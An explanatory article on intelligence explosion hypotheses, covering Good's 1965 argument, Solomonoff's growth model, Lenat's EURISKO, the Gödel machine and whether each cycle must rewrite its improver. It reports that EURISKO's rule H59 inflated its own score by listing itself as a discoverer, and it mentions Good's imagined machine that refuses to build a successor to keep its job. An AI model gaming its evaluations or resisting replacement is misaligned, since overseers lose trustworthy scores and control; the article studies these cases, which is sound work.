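# Intelligence explosion hypotheses: must each improvement rewrite what produces the next one?

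## What an intelligence explosion is and what can change from one cycle to the next

An intelligence explosion is a predicted runaway acceleration in the development of artificial intelligence (AI), in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor that is better at the same work. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Mathematicians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since proposed their own versions, which all keep this loop but differ on what must change in each cycle.

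One trip round the loop is a *cycle*. For example, a software company might ask its coding agent (a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and look at the results) to improve next year's agent. The agent suggests changes, tests identify the ones that help, engineers approve them, and the company deploys a new version. The second cycle begins when the new version starts the same task.

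The *improver* is whatever proposes, tests and installs the changes. In the example, the agent is only part of the improver, because the tests and the engineers also decide which changes go in. The *content base* is what the improver works on and adds to: code, designs, data and knowledge. An improver is *fixed* if its own results don't change it, however much the content base grows, and *rewritten* if what a cycle produces changes it. Some writers call the first case weak self-improvement and the second strong self-improvement.

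Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, illustrate the boundary between the two with a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to its training data changes what the robot has learned. The rule that picks which failed grasps need correcting is part of the robot's learning procedure. Whatever changes that rule is the improver, which may be a person, a fixed rule, a search program or a component that itself learns. A fixed improver can produce better learning procedures, and so better robots, round after round.

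The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is usually called *recursive self-improvement*, but authors define the term differently. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who brought the term into use in 2001, meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it far more broadly, to include a system that edits its own files, a system that builds a separate new one, and even cases where humans still do nearly all the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also allows the loop to run through a mix of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, with no program that rewrites itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that software researchers now apply the term to loops that improve prompts, tools or memory while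 the underlying model stays the same. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore depend on the definition.

### Two meanings of architecture

The word "architecture" is similarly ambiguous. In machine learning, a network architecture is the layout of a neural network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and what operation each performs. The best-known example is the transformer, which today's large language models use. But people also use "architecture" for the whole process that produces the next system, including the programs, training runs, tests, people and decisions.

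The question about intelligence explosions could mean whether they need new kinds of network or, more broadly, whether each cycle has to rewrite the process that will run the next one. That process might instead stay the same while knowledge, speed, copies or data accumulate. Answering the narrower question tells us very little about the broader one. For example, in neural architecture search, a controller program proposes network layouts and learns from how well each performs after training. Every round can produce a new layout, but, as Luo and colleagues point out, the rule that trains the controller stays fixed. Conversely, a laboratory could keep the transformer for ten years while replacing its training scripts, tests and way of choosing experiments every month.

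There is some evidence on the narrow question. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose roughly threefold a year over the past decade, meaning that each year systems needed about a third as much computation to reach the same performance. They attribute most of this gain to many small changes and little to rare breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Some of the small changes alter the network, so the estimate does not show that the same gain was possible with a fixed layout. But it makes it hard to argue that fast progress needs a breakthrough on the transformer's scale every cycle. The wide question stays open because the researchers, their tools and their methods also changed throughout that decade.

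### The layers of a present-day system

Developers of a large model start with chips and a network architecture. They pretrain the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human data. Then they fine-tune it in several stages, many of which use reinforcement learning, which rewards success on practice tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of computation. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers inside the network, which normally stay frozen afterwards. The frozen model is surrounded by a *scaffold*, also called a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory, tests and the way the software divides up tasks. The research organisation around all of this chooses what to try and what to keep.

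Suppose version 1 of the coding agent works on version 2. Its changes could land in any of these layers.

| Layer | What the agent might do | Does this change the improver? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Design a better chip for the existing factories | It runs faster or in more copies, by the same method |
| Network architecture | Lay out version 2's network differently | Yes, once version 2 takes over the work |
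| Weights | Fine-tune its own model | Yes, as soon as the tuned model does the work |
| Training procedure | Write a new reward or a new training recipe | Yes, at once if the recipe is part of the improver, and again when the model it trains takes over |
| Training data | Save solved problems for version 2 to learn from | Only through the model that learns from them; the recipe stays |
| Scaffold | Rewrite prompts, tools, memory or tests | Yes, if it is the scaffold the agent itself runs in |
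| Research organisation | Change who picks experiments and which results count | Yes, even if every model stays the same |

Faster chips are hard to classify. They can let the same agent do in a day what used to take a week, and Ord includes them among the loops that might drive an explosion, but the agent still proposes and judges changes exactly as before. They change the improver only if it is defined to include its speed and number of copies as well as its method. Part of the disagreement over whether an explosion needs rewriting is about which definition to use. The narrower definition, which doesn't count changes in speed or copies as rewriting, has the advantage of separating two mechanisms that could fail for different reasons.

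In most of the other rows, the answer depends on who does the work next. One example is AIDE², an experimental system in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inner agent's scaffold went through a series of accepted rewrites during the main run, while the outer agent stayed the same. If the inner agent took over the outer agent's job, the same edits would count as rewriting the improver.

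Frozen weights are therefore poor evidence that the improver is fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a coding agent as frozen weights W plus code and scaffold C that the agent may rewrite, and examines whether the set of changes the agent can reach stays the same. The paper argues that if that set is fixed and quality has an upper bound, improvement runs into diminishing returns. This conclusion depends largely on the upper bound, since improvement towards any bound must eventually level off. The more useful part of the argument is the warning that an agent with frozen W may still enlarge that set by rewriting C.

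### The improver's index

Liu and colleagues, in their survey of November 2026, give a compact notation for all this:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $X^{(k)}$ is the target, which is what is being modified at step $k$. It can be a model, a scaffold, a training environment or the improver itself. $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, such as test results or a person's comments. $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, which uses the feedback to propose, evaluate, select and apply changes. The result is the target at step $k+1$. For the coding agent, $X^{(1)}$ might be the scaffold of the next version, $\Phi^{(1)}$ a list of failed tests, and $\mathcal{I}^{(1)}$ the current agent together with the test suite and the engineers who approve its edits.

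The small $k$ on the improver carries the distinction. With a fixed improver it can go, because the same $\mathcal{I}$ acts at every step:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

The target can still get better every time, and fresh feedback can still arrive. With a rewritten improver the index has to stay, and in the purest case the improver is its own target:

$$\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(\mathcal{I}^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

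A changing index is necessary but not sufficient for a rewritten improver. If the company's engineers replace the agent's test suite each spring for their own reasons, $\mathcal{I}^{(2)}$ differs from $\mathcal{I}^{(1)}$, but the loop did not cause the change. Luo and colleagues likewise say that changing an improver's code in every round is not recursive if a designer supplies the changes, or if they come from a search that learns nothing from earlier rounds.

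An improver can change without getting better. Luo and colleagues propose two comparisons to test whether it has improved. The first gives new failures to an improver that has kept what it learned from earlier repairs and to its earlier version without that knowledge. Each writes a learning procedure, and the procedures train identical learners on identical budgets. The experienced improver's learner must perform better. In the second, the improver revises itself once with its acquired knowledge and once without it. The revision made with that knowledge must outperform both the other revision and the original improver. In the studies of physical robots they reviewed, some systems changed the improver's knowledge or tools, but no study had isolated a gain due to recursion.

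Almost any improver has a part that changes and a part that does not. If the company fine-tunes its agent every month on records of the agent's own past repairs, always with the same recipe, then only the agent that proposes next month's repairs changes. Luo and colleagues count this as a changed improver because they focus on which component changes with the history of revisions, even if an outer recipe stays fixed. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that everything must be open to rewriting. The harder question is whether the fixed part limits how much the rest can improve.

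### Code, data and cooperation

While the layers classify changes by where they occur, Genewein and colleagues classify recursive improvement by what carries a gain to the next generation, using labels borrowed from human evolution.

Their *genetic* route consists of changes to code and designs: network architectures, training algorithms, chip designs and manufacturing processes. These determine how capable a system could become in principle, given ideal data and enough computation, and how efficiently it turns both into ability. Because an AI system's code can change in an afternoon, while human genes change slowly, Genewein and colleagues think this route could matter far more for machines than it has for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

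In the *memetic* route, improvements are passed on as data. An AI system uses computation to produce a proof, a software tool, a simulator or a set of notes, and later systems that can reuse the result don't have to repeat the work. Some of these results are used to train the next model, and others are kept in a store that models consult while they work. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network guides a search through possible moves, and the search finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then brings the network closer to the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next search, while the program's design stays the same throughout.

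Someone who thinks a fixed process is enough can point to AlphaZero's unchanged search rules, network layout and training recipe. An opponent can reply that the network helps generate its own training data, so part of the improver changes with every round. Both descriptions are correct, because the training procedure stays fixed while the network changes. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaZero as a case where recursive improvement plateaued because of diminishing returns, so it is at best evidence that a fixed design can greatly improve a system in a closed game.

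Division of labour drives the *cooperative* route. Specialists use resources more efficiently, the savings support a larger group, and a larger group has room for more kinds of specialist. In the report's example, Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, whatever books he owned. An AI collective could reorganise itself while all its members ran on the same frozen weights, which would rewrite the improver in the wide sense without changing any network. It is uncertain how much improvement this route can produce. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel, with only superficial specialisation.

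### Steady, accelerating and singular growth

None of these routes implies a particular speed, and discussions of explosions often run three quite different outcomes together.

In growth models, steady progress means growth at a constant percentage rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". That is extremely fast, but if the factor stays at ten each year, the growth rate is not rising and there is no explosion.

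Accelerating progress means that the growth rate rises. Ord gives the example of a measure of capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30, and so on. After twelve months it has grown about 310-fold, against about 3.1-fold at a constant 10 per cent. If the pattern continues, the measure eventually outgrows any exponential, but it remains finite on every date.

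Under *singular growth*, the measure in the mathematical model passes every finite level before a particular date. An example is 10/(10 − t), with t in years. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine, and 100 after about nine years and eleven months, and has no finite value at year ten. Mathematicians call this a singularity, though the word is also used popularly for any rapid takeover of progress by machines. Singular growth has stricter conditions than acceleration, including one on how quickly the cycles get shorter. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects any such real quantity to reach infinity; the usual view is that the model would stop fitting first.

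Whether progress is steady or accelerating also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale of winning odds. A claim that AI progress is accelerating can therefore be checked only if it specifies a measure.

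Whether the improver is fixed or rewritten does not determine whether progress is steady or explosive. Liu and colleagues caution that even a demonstrated gain in an improver's ability over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration. Ord thinks a fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would make some gains but would be very unlikely to take off. Ord also describes economic models in which AI researchers never become better than human ones. They only come to need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them, and under some assumptions about the returns to research that is enough for singular growth.

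## Good's 1965 argument and the first models of the loop

Later writers usually quote a passage near the start of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good concludes that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

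The first machine in Good's argument is ultraintelligent, which by definition means it is already far beyond the best human at every kind of thinking. The definition does not cover how to get there from a machine of ordinary human ability. Good thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, though he gives no derivation of the factor of two. His earlier versions of the argument start with less capable machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM, the starting point is a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that is merely "good enough" to design a better one.

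The definition is also stronger than the inference requires. The next step depends only on skill at designing machines, so the inference would still hold for a machine that surpassed every human engineer but wrote bad poetry.

Good's phrase "even better machines" leaves a gap, because his definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than people can design a more intelligent machine than any that people can design. So if people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. This works unless people had already reached the best possible design. Good's famous passage also leaves the repetition implicit, as Ord notes. The introduction to Good's paper comes closer to stating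 it, predicting that ultraintelligent machines will design all later ones.

### A successor or a rewritten self

Good's machine designs other machines and doesn't have to alter itself. The paper's next paragraph mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replies that the machine could still improve itself gradually, "by acquiring new equipment". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good gives the same answer for a selfish machine, which could improve itself "by becoming larger". Good treated self-improvement as a fallback, and both examples involve adding hardware, with no mention of a program editing its own code.

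Some later retellings treat the fallback as Good's main idea. Yudkowsky, on a personal website, describes Good's explosion as the work of an AI smart enough to rewrite itself, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Good the idea of a machine that redesigns itself faster than human engineers could. Sienicki and Sienicki read Good more broadly, as describing a feedback process in technology, and Good's text supports this reading.

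Good's 1959 lecture describes a process that changes its own way of changing. It defines learning as modifying a procedure, in light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those modifications is a "procedure of type II", and type II learning improves that method. In the terms used here, ordinary learning can have a fixed improver, while type II learning rewrites the improver. Good used the idea to speculate about layers of the brain's cortex, but did not use it when the lecture reached the explosion a few pages later. He expected the method of design to change, and in 1965 declined to guess what principles later machines would devise, but this was a forecast about the explosion, not a premise of his argument for it.

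### What the argument leaves unmeasured

The 1965 passage doesn't give the size of each improvement, and machines could keep improving without ever passing a low ceiling. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors add 10, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, but the scores never reach 120.

Good's argument also includes no timescale. If each design took ten years and improved on the last by one per cent, the loop would run as he described but would be too slow to call an explosion. Someone would also have to pay for and build each design, and Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be extremely expensive.

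Good does not say in the 1965 passage when the steps run out, but in his 1962 essay he considers the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. In one of its notes, he suggests that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. He judged it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but this was not part of the argument.

Good's dates for the first ultraintelligent machine were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in the 1965 paper he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. These errors count against his estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against his conditional claim about what would follow once it existed.

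### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, quantified the loop twenty years later in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His starting machine is much less capable than Good's. It solves problems about as well as a person in a few fields, including computer science. Training it is expensive, but copying it is cheap because its memory can be transferred directly to another machine. Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand copies would roughly match the world's community of creative computer scientists.

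At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this progress depends on how many researchers work on it. Once the artificial community is as large as the human one, there are twice as many researchers and the halving time drops to two years. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial researchers for the same money, and they make computing cheaper still. Two equations describe this:

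$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

Here $c$ is the size of the whole research community, with the human community counted as 1, and $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. $R$ is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. At $R = 1$, a year's spending at starting prices buys the equivalent of the entire human community. The constant $A$ is $(\ln 2)/4$, or about 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years while $c$ stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives

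$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A}{2}\left(c^2 - 1\right)$$

The squared term makes the growth explosive. Once the community is large, doubling it roughly quadruples its rate of growth, and for any positive $R$ it reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff gives the wait as 4.62 years for $R = 1$, 11.11 years for $R = 0.1$ and 21.51 years for $R = 0.01$. An exact solution makes each wait about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget from $R = 1$ to $R = 0.01$ therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

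Solomonoff's own forecast used the middle figure, $R = 0.1$. A machine with the computing power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million, and $R = 0.1$ corresponds to spending $10 million a year from then on. After eleven years, that spending would produce a community only about 4.3 times the size of the human one if the artificial researchers did nothing to make computing cheaper, so the rest of the growth in the model comes from their making it cheaper.

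Solomonoff predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 within those eleven years and did not take the infinity literally. Even this prediction relies on the equations holding until shortly before the infinite point. With $R = 0.1$, the community reaches ten times human size about fourteen months before that point, and a hundred times about six weeks before it.

No variable in these equations represents how intelligent a researcher is. The essay lists a machine that can usefully work on its own improvement as a milestone, but places it on the way to human-level AI. After that level, the growth comes from cheaper computing and more researchers of the same kind. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) points out that this is a model of one technological community, not of technology in general. The survey also covers later variants by Hans Moravec and Ray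 Kurzweil, who tried other relations between knowledge and computing power.

### Two years, one year, six months

A simpler version of the model circulates under Solomonoff's name, and Ord tells it that way, although its series of dates does not appear in the 1985 essay. Chalmers quotes it from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. AI researchers of human ability take over the work that doubles computing speed, and their first doubling takes two years. They move to the new computers, think twice as fast, and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

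$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

After $n$ doublings, $4/2^n$ years remain until year four. After ten doublings, the researchers are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are a million times faster and two minutes remain.

The researchers have the same design on the last day as on the first, and each cycle changes only how fast they work. If a change of speed alone doesn't count as rewriting, the improver stays fixed while growth becomes infinite in finite time, so a runaway doesn't logically require each cycle to rewrite the process that runs the next one.

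Here, though, the explosion is in speed, and Good was writing about intelligence. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and notes that they would combine well. If each new machine were twice as fast and also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level by year four. On a futurist mailing list in 1996, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness. William Kitchen (1996) answered in the same thread that it doesn't have to be, since the researchers start at human level and only need more speed. That argument is enough for an explosion in the amount of research, but it doesn't show that a very fast human-level mind could solve every problem that a cleverer one could.

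### Testing the premises

The four-year date depends on three assumptions: research time falls in proportion to computing speed, every doubling takes the same amount of work, and nothing else delays a cycle.

Yudkowsky maintained in the 1996 exchange that recursive doubling would outrun any task, however its difficulty grew. That may hold for tasks that people give to the computers, but it can't be assumed for the task of improving the computers, which is the source of their speed. Suppose each doubling needs $g$ times as much work as the one before. If $g$ is below 2, the whole series of doublings takes $4/(2-g)$ years. At $g = 1.5$, the series ends in year eight instead of year four. At $g = 2$, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is steady.

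The history of computer chips gives a rough value for $g$. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the usual pace of doubling in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Equitable Growth, a US economics think tank, counts about 25 doublings in its *Must-Read* comment on the research. An 18-fold rise over 25 doublings means that each doubling takes about 12 per cent more work than the last, so $g$ is about 1.12 and the date moves only to about year 4.6.

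This is probably too favourable, because it counts only people. Kitchen had pointed out in 1996 that chip designers already relied on compilers, simulators and automatic layout tools, which ran on the latest computers. Past doublings therefore had the help of earlier ones and still did not speed up. If those tools had multiplied each designer's output in full proportion to computing speed, the work behind each doubling would have more than doubled every time, and the series would not converge. The tools surely helped less than that, since people still did much of the thinking at their own pace. But the true value of $g$ is above 1.12, and we can't tell how far above from the record of steady doubling. Kitchen expected AI designers at most to shorten the doubling time, which would then stay constant.

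The result can still hold if research time falls less than in proportion to speed. If doubling the speed cuts research time only to two thirds, the series adds up to six years, or about eight with $g = 1.12$.

Solomonoff's version depends on a slightly different assumption, that output rises in proportion to the number of researchers. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that output would rise much faster, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to one another. Ord points to the opposite effect in the history of chips, where researchers duplicate each other's work. Ten thousand copies of one design might be especially prone to such duplication because they would have the same ideas.

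The assumption that nothing else delays a cycle is the weakest. New chips have to be manufactured, and Ord notes that there are limits to how quickly a new generation can come out, particularly if it needs a new manufacturing method. Solomonoff's equations leave this out because they treat money as turning into working researchers immediately. Suppose that a tenth of the first two-year cycle, about ten weeks, is spent making and testing the chips, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten it. The cycles then last 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.65 years and so on, and never less than ten weeks. Ten doublings take 5.6 years instead of four. After that, speed grows about 32-fold a year, compared with roughly 1.4-fold at the start, but it no longer becomes infinite on any date. The researchers could get the cycle below ten weeks only by changing how chips are made and tested, not just by running faster.

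## Early programs that could change their own rules

The researchers in Solomonoff's equations become cheaper and more numerous but never change how they work. By the time he published them, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that could edit its own methods. Lenat built it because an earlier program had stopped producing useful results.

The earlier program was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in 1976. AM looked for interesting mathematics rather than solving a set problem. As Lenat explained in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), it started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. The heuristics added small tasks to a ranked list, with reasons for doing each one. AM carried out the top task, added any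 new concepts and tasks that resulted, and started again.

In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson traces one chain of discoveries by the program AM. AM got from union to addition, and from addition to multiplication. It then applied a heuristic for studying the inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another heuristic, for looking at extreme cases, led it to numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.

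After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce junk, such as a definition of numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. AM could not change its own heuristics, and Lenat's explanation was that they suited sets, while AM was by then working on numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly.

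### Rules that edit rules

Lenat's remedy was to let the program work on its heuristics the same way it worked on its concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stores every concept as a "unit", a record with named slots for details such as its definition, its examples and who or what created it. Each heuristic is also a unit, with slots for when it applies and what it does. Any heuristic that can generalise, specialise or combine concepts can therefore do the same to other heuristics.

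Each unit also has a score between 0 and 1,000, called its Worth. The score rises when the unit proves useful and falls when it wastes time, and EURISKO gives priority to high-scoring rules.

In one of Lenat's examples, a rule called H12 had worked many times, and another rule recommended generalising anything with such a record. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, so EURISKO made a looser copy by replacing "and" with "or". The copy passed its first, quick relevance check much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. Most of the new rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about "and" and "or" survived, as did a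 variant of one other.

EURISKO rarely produced useful new rules. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Only 11 of these were valuable new heuristics, and Lenat admitted that none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows about $10^{50}$ designs for a single ship. Lenat added 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser, turned the differences into design rules, and used those rules to guide the next round of changes. According to Johnson, it went through about 10,000 battles.

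EURISKO won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most other entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. In the first exchange of a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and destroyed only about five, but its fleet was large enough to absorb the losses. After four exchanges it had 46 ships left and the enemy had one, which it destroyed in the next.

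Much of the fleet's strength came from loopholes. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again, and the organisers asked Lenat not to come back. Many of EURISKO's old designs had become illegal or useless, but its more general rules still worked. One of them recommended nearly extreme choices, and it quickly led to a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet.

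This second win is the best evidence that EURISKO's own results had made it a better designer. The evidence would be stronger if Lenat had also given the 1982 problem to a copy without the learned rules, a kind of comparison Luo and colleagues now propose for robots. Lenat also helped improve EURISKO by going through the night's results every morning, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the 1981 win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

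### What stayed fixed in EURISKO

One of the first rules EURISKO created, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat investigated why it was rated so highly and found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a promising conjecture. This kind of exploit was hard to stop because the rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat finally added a small "meta-level" of code that the rules could not edit.

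Although EURISKO seemed able to rewrite everything, Lenat had fixed one part of it because complete freedom had made the scores meaningless. Other parts hardly changed in practice. Lenat had stored the main control loop as units so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs. Only about half of EURISKO's own functions were stored as units, and its attempts at programming succeeded only on those. The general operations for combining and altering units also stayed much the same, and Lenat did not expect new ones to turn up often.

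### Why AM worked and then stalled

Lenat had expected discovering heuristics to be much like discovering mathematics, but for years nearly all the rules EURISKO produced were useless or worse. His eventual explanation, which he and John Seely Brown develop in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), starts from how AM represented its concepts.

AM defined each concept by a short program in the language Lisp. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a working definition of another sensible concept, a list of lists. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to a short Lisp program often produce another meaningful piece of mathematics. AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, and Lenat came to see its success as something of a fluke. As its definitions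 grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes became much less likely to produce anything meaningful.

Heuristics had this problem from the start. Each consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and some blocks were over a page long. Lenat gradually split them into dozens of more specific slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. The same editing operations then began to produce good rules because the language for expressing rules was better. Lenat did most of the work of designing that language, though EURISKO later added some new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

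In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, gives a different reason for AM's stall. Haase argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to form more. AM got from sets to numbers with a rule called CANONIZE, which turned any two collections of the same size into identical strings of tokens that Lenat called numbers. But CANONIZE recognised only a few patterns in the structure of lists, and its output had no such structure left, so it never worked again. Haase suggests that a fixed set of rules could continue indefinitely, without being rewritten, if its output always came in a form that the rules could take as input.

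The two explanations are compatible, but neither has had a proper test. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures. EURISKO was even harder to study because Lenat kept its source code to himself. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame found it in a Stanford archive. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, another user has since run the EURISKO code with almost no changes, so someone could now do the missing experiments.

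### The Gödel machine

EURISKO tested a change by trying it and scoring the results, which is how H59 got a high score. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter test. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine begins with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program, the proof searcher, that runs alongside it. The searcher has a list of axioms describing the machine's hardware, its initial software, what it knows about its environment, and its *utility*, the quantity it should maximise. Utility at time $t$ is the total reward that the machine can expect from then until it stops, at time $T$:

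$$u(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The searcher works through candidate rewrites and candidate proofs until it finds a proof of one particular statement about a rewrite:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. It can also change its definition of utility if it first proves that the change is worthwhile under the current definition. In the earlier notation, this is the pure case in which the improver is its own target.

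Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The short proof relies on the fact that the option to keep searching includes every other rewrite the searcher might find later, even better ones. Proving that rewriting now is better than continuing to search therefore also proves that it is better than waiting for those alternatives. So the machine can't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one unless taking the small gain now has higher expected utility than waiting.

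The theorem assumes that someone can write down the utility and the relevant facts about the environment as axioms. The axioms must also be true, because a proof from consistent but false axioms could justify a harmful rewrite. The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so a Gödel machine that never finds a proof still satisfies it while running its original program forever.

A Gödel machine might manage to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But to prove that a different prompt would make it more useful, a coding agent would need axioms about programmers, their projects and its own neural network. Finding a proof is also extremely slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits is very short for a proof about a real program. In *From Seed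 AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classes the Gödel machine as a brute-force method and concludes that such methods are optimal in theory but not feasible in practice.

Yampolskiy also points to an obstacle that faster computers would not remove. Suppose the rewrite would install a better proof searcher that uses the same axioms. The machine could justify trusting the new searcher's decisions by proving that whatever follows from those axioms is true, but Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this strength can prove that about itself. The machine could still adopt a faster program whose behaviour it can check directly, but it would have difficulty justifying the open-ended improvements that matter most for an explosion. The later Darwin Gödel Machine avoids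 these difficulties by testing changes instead of proving that they help, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

Some AI researchers concluded from decades of such disappointments that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, sets out the case for this view, then rejects it. He notes the irony that critics most often cite AM and EURISKO, the programs that had come closest to succeeding.

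Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls *universality*, above which a learner can keep improving itself indefinitely. He distinguishes this from speed and from the ability to build something equally intelligent. People might be able to create an AI as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the AI could go any further.

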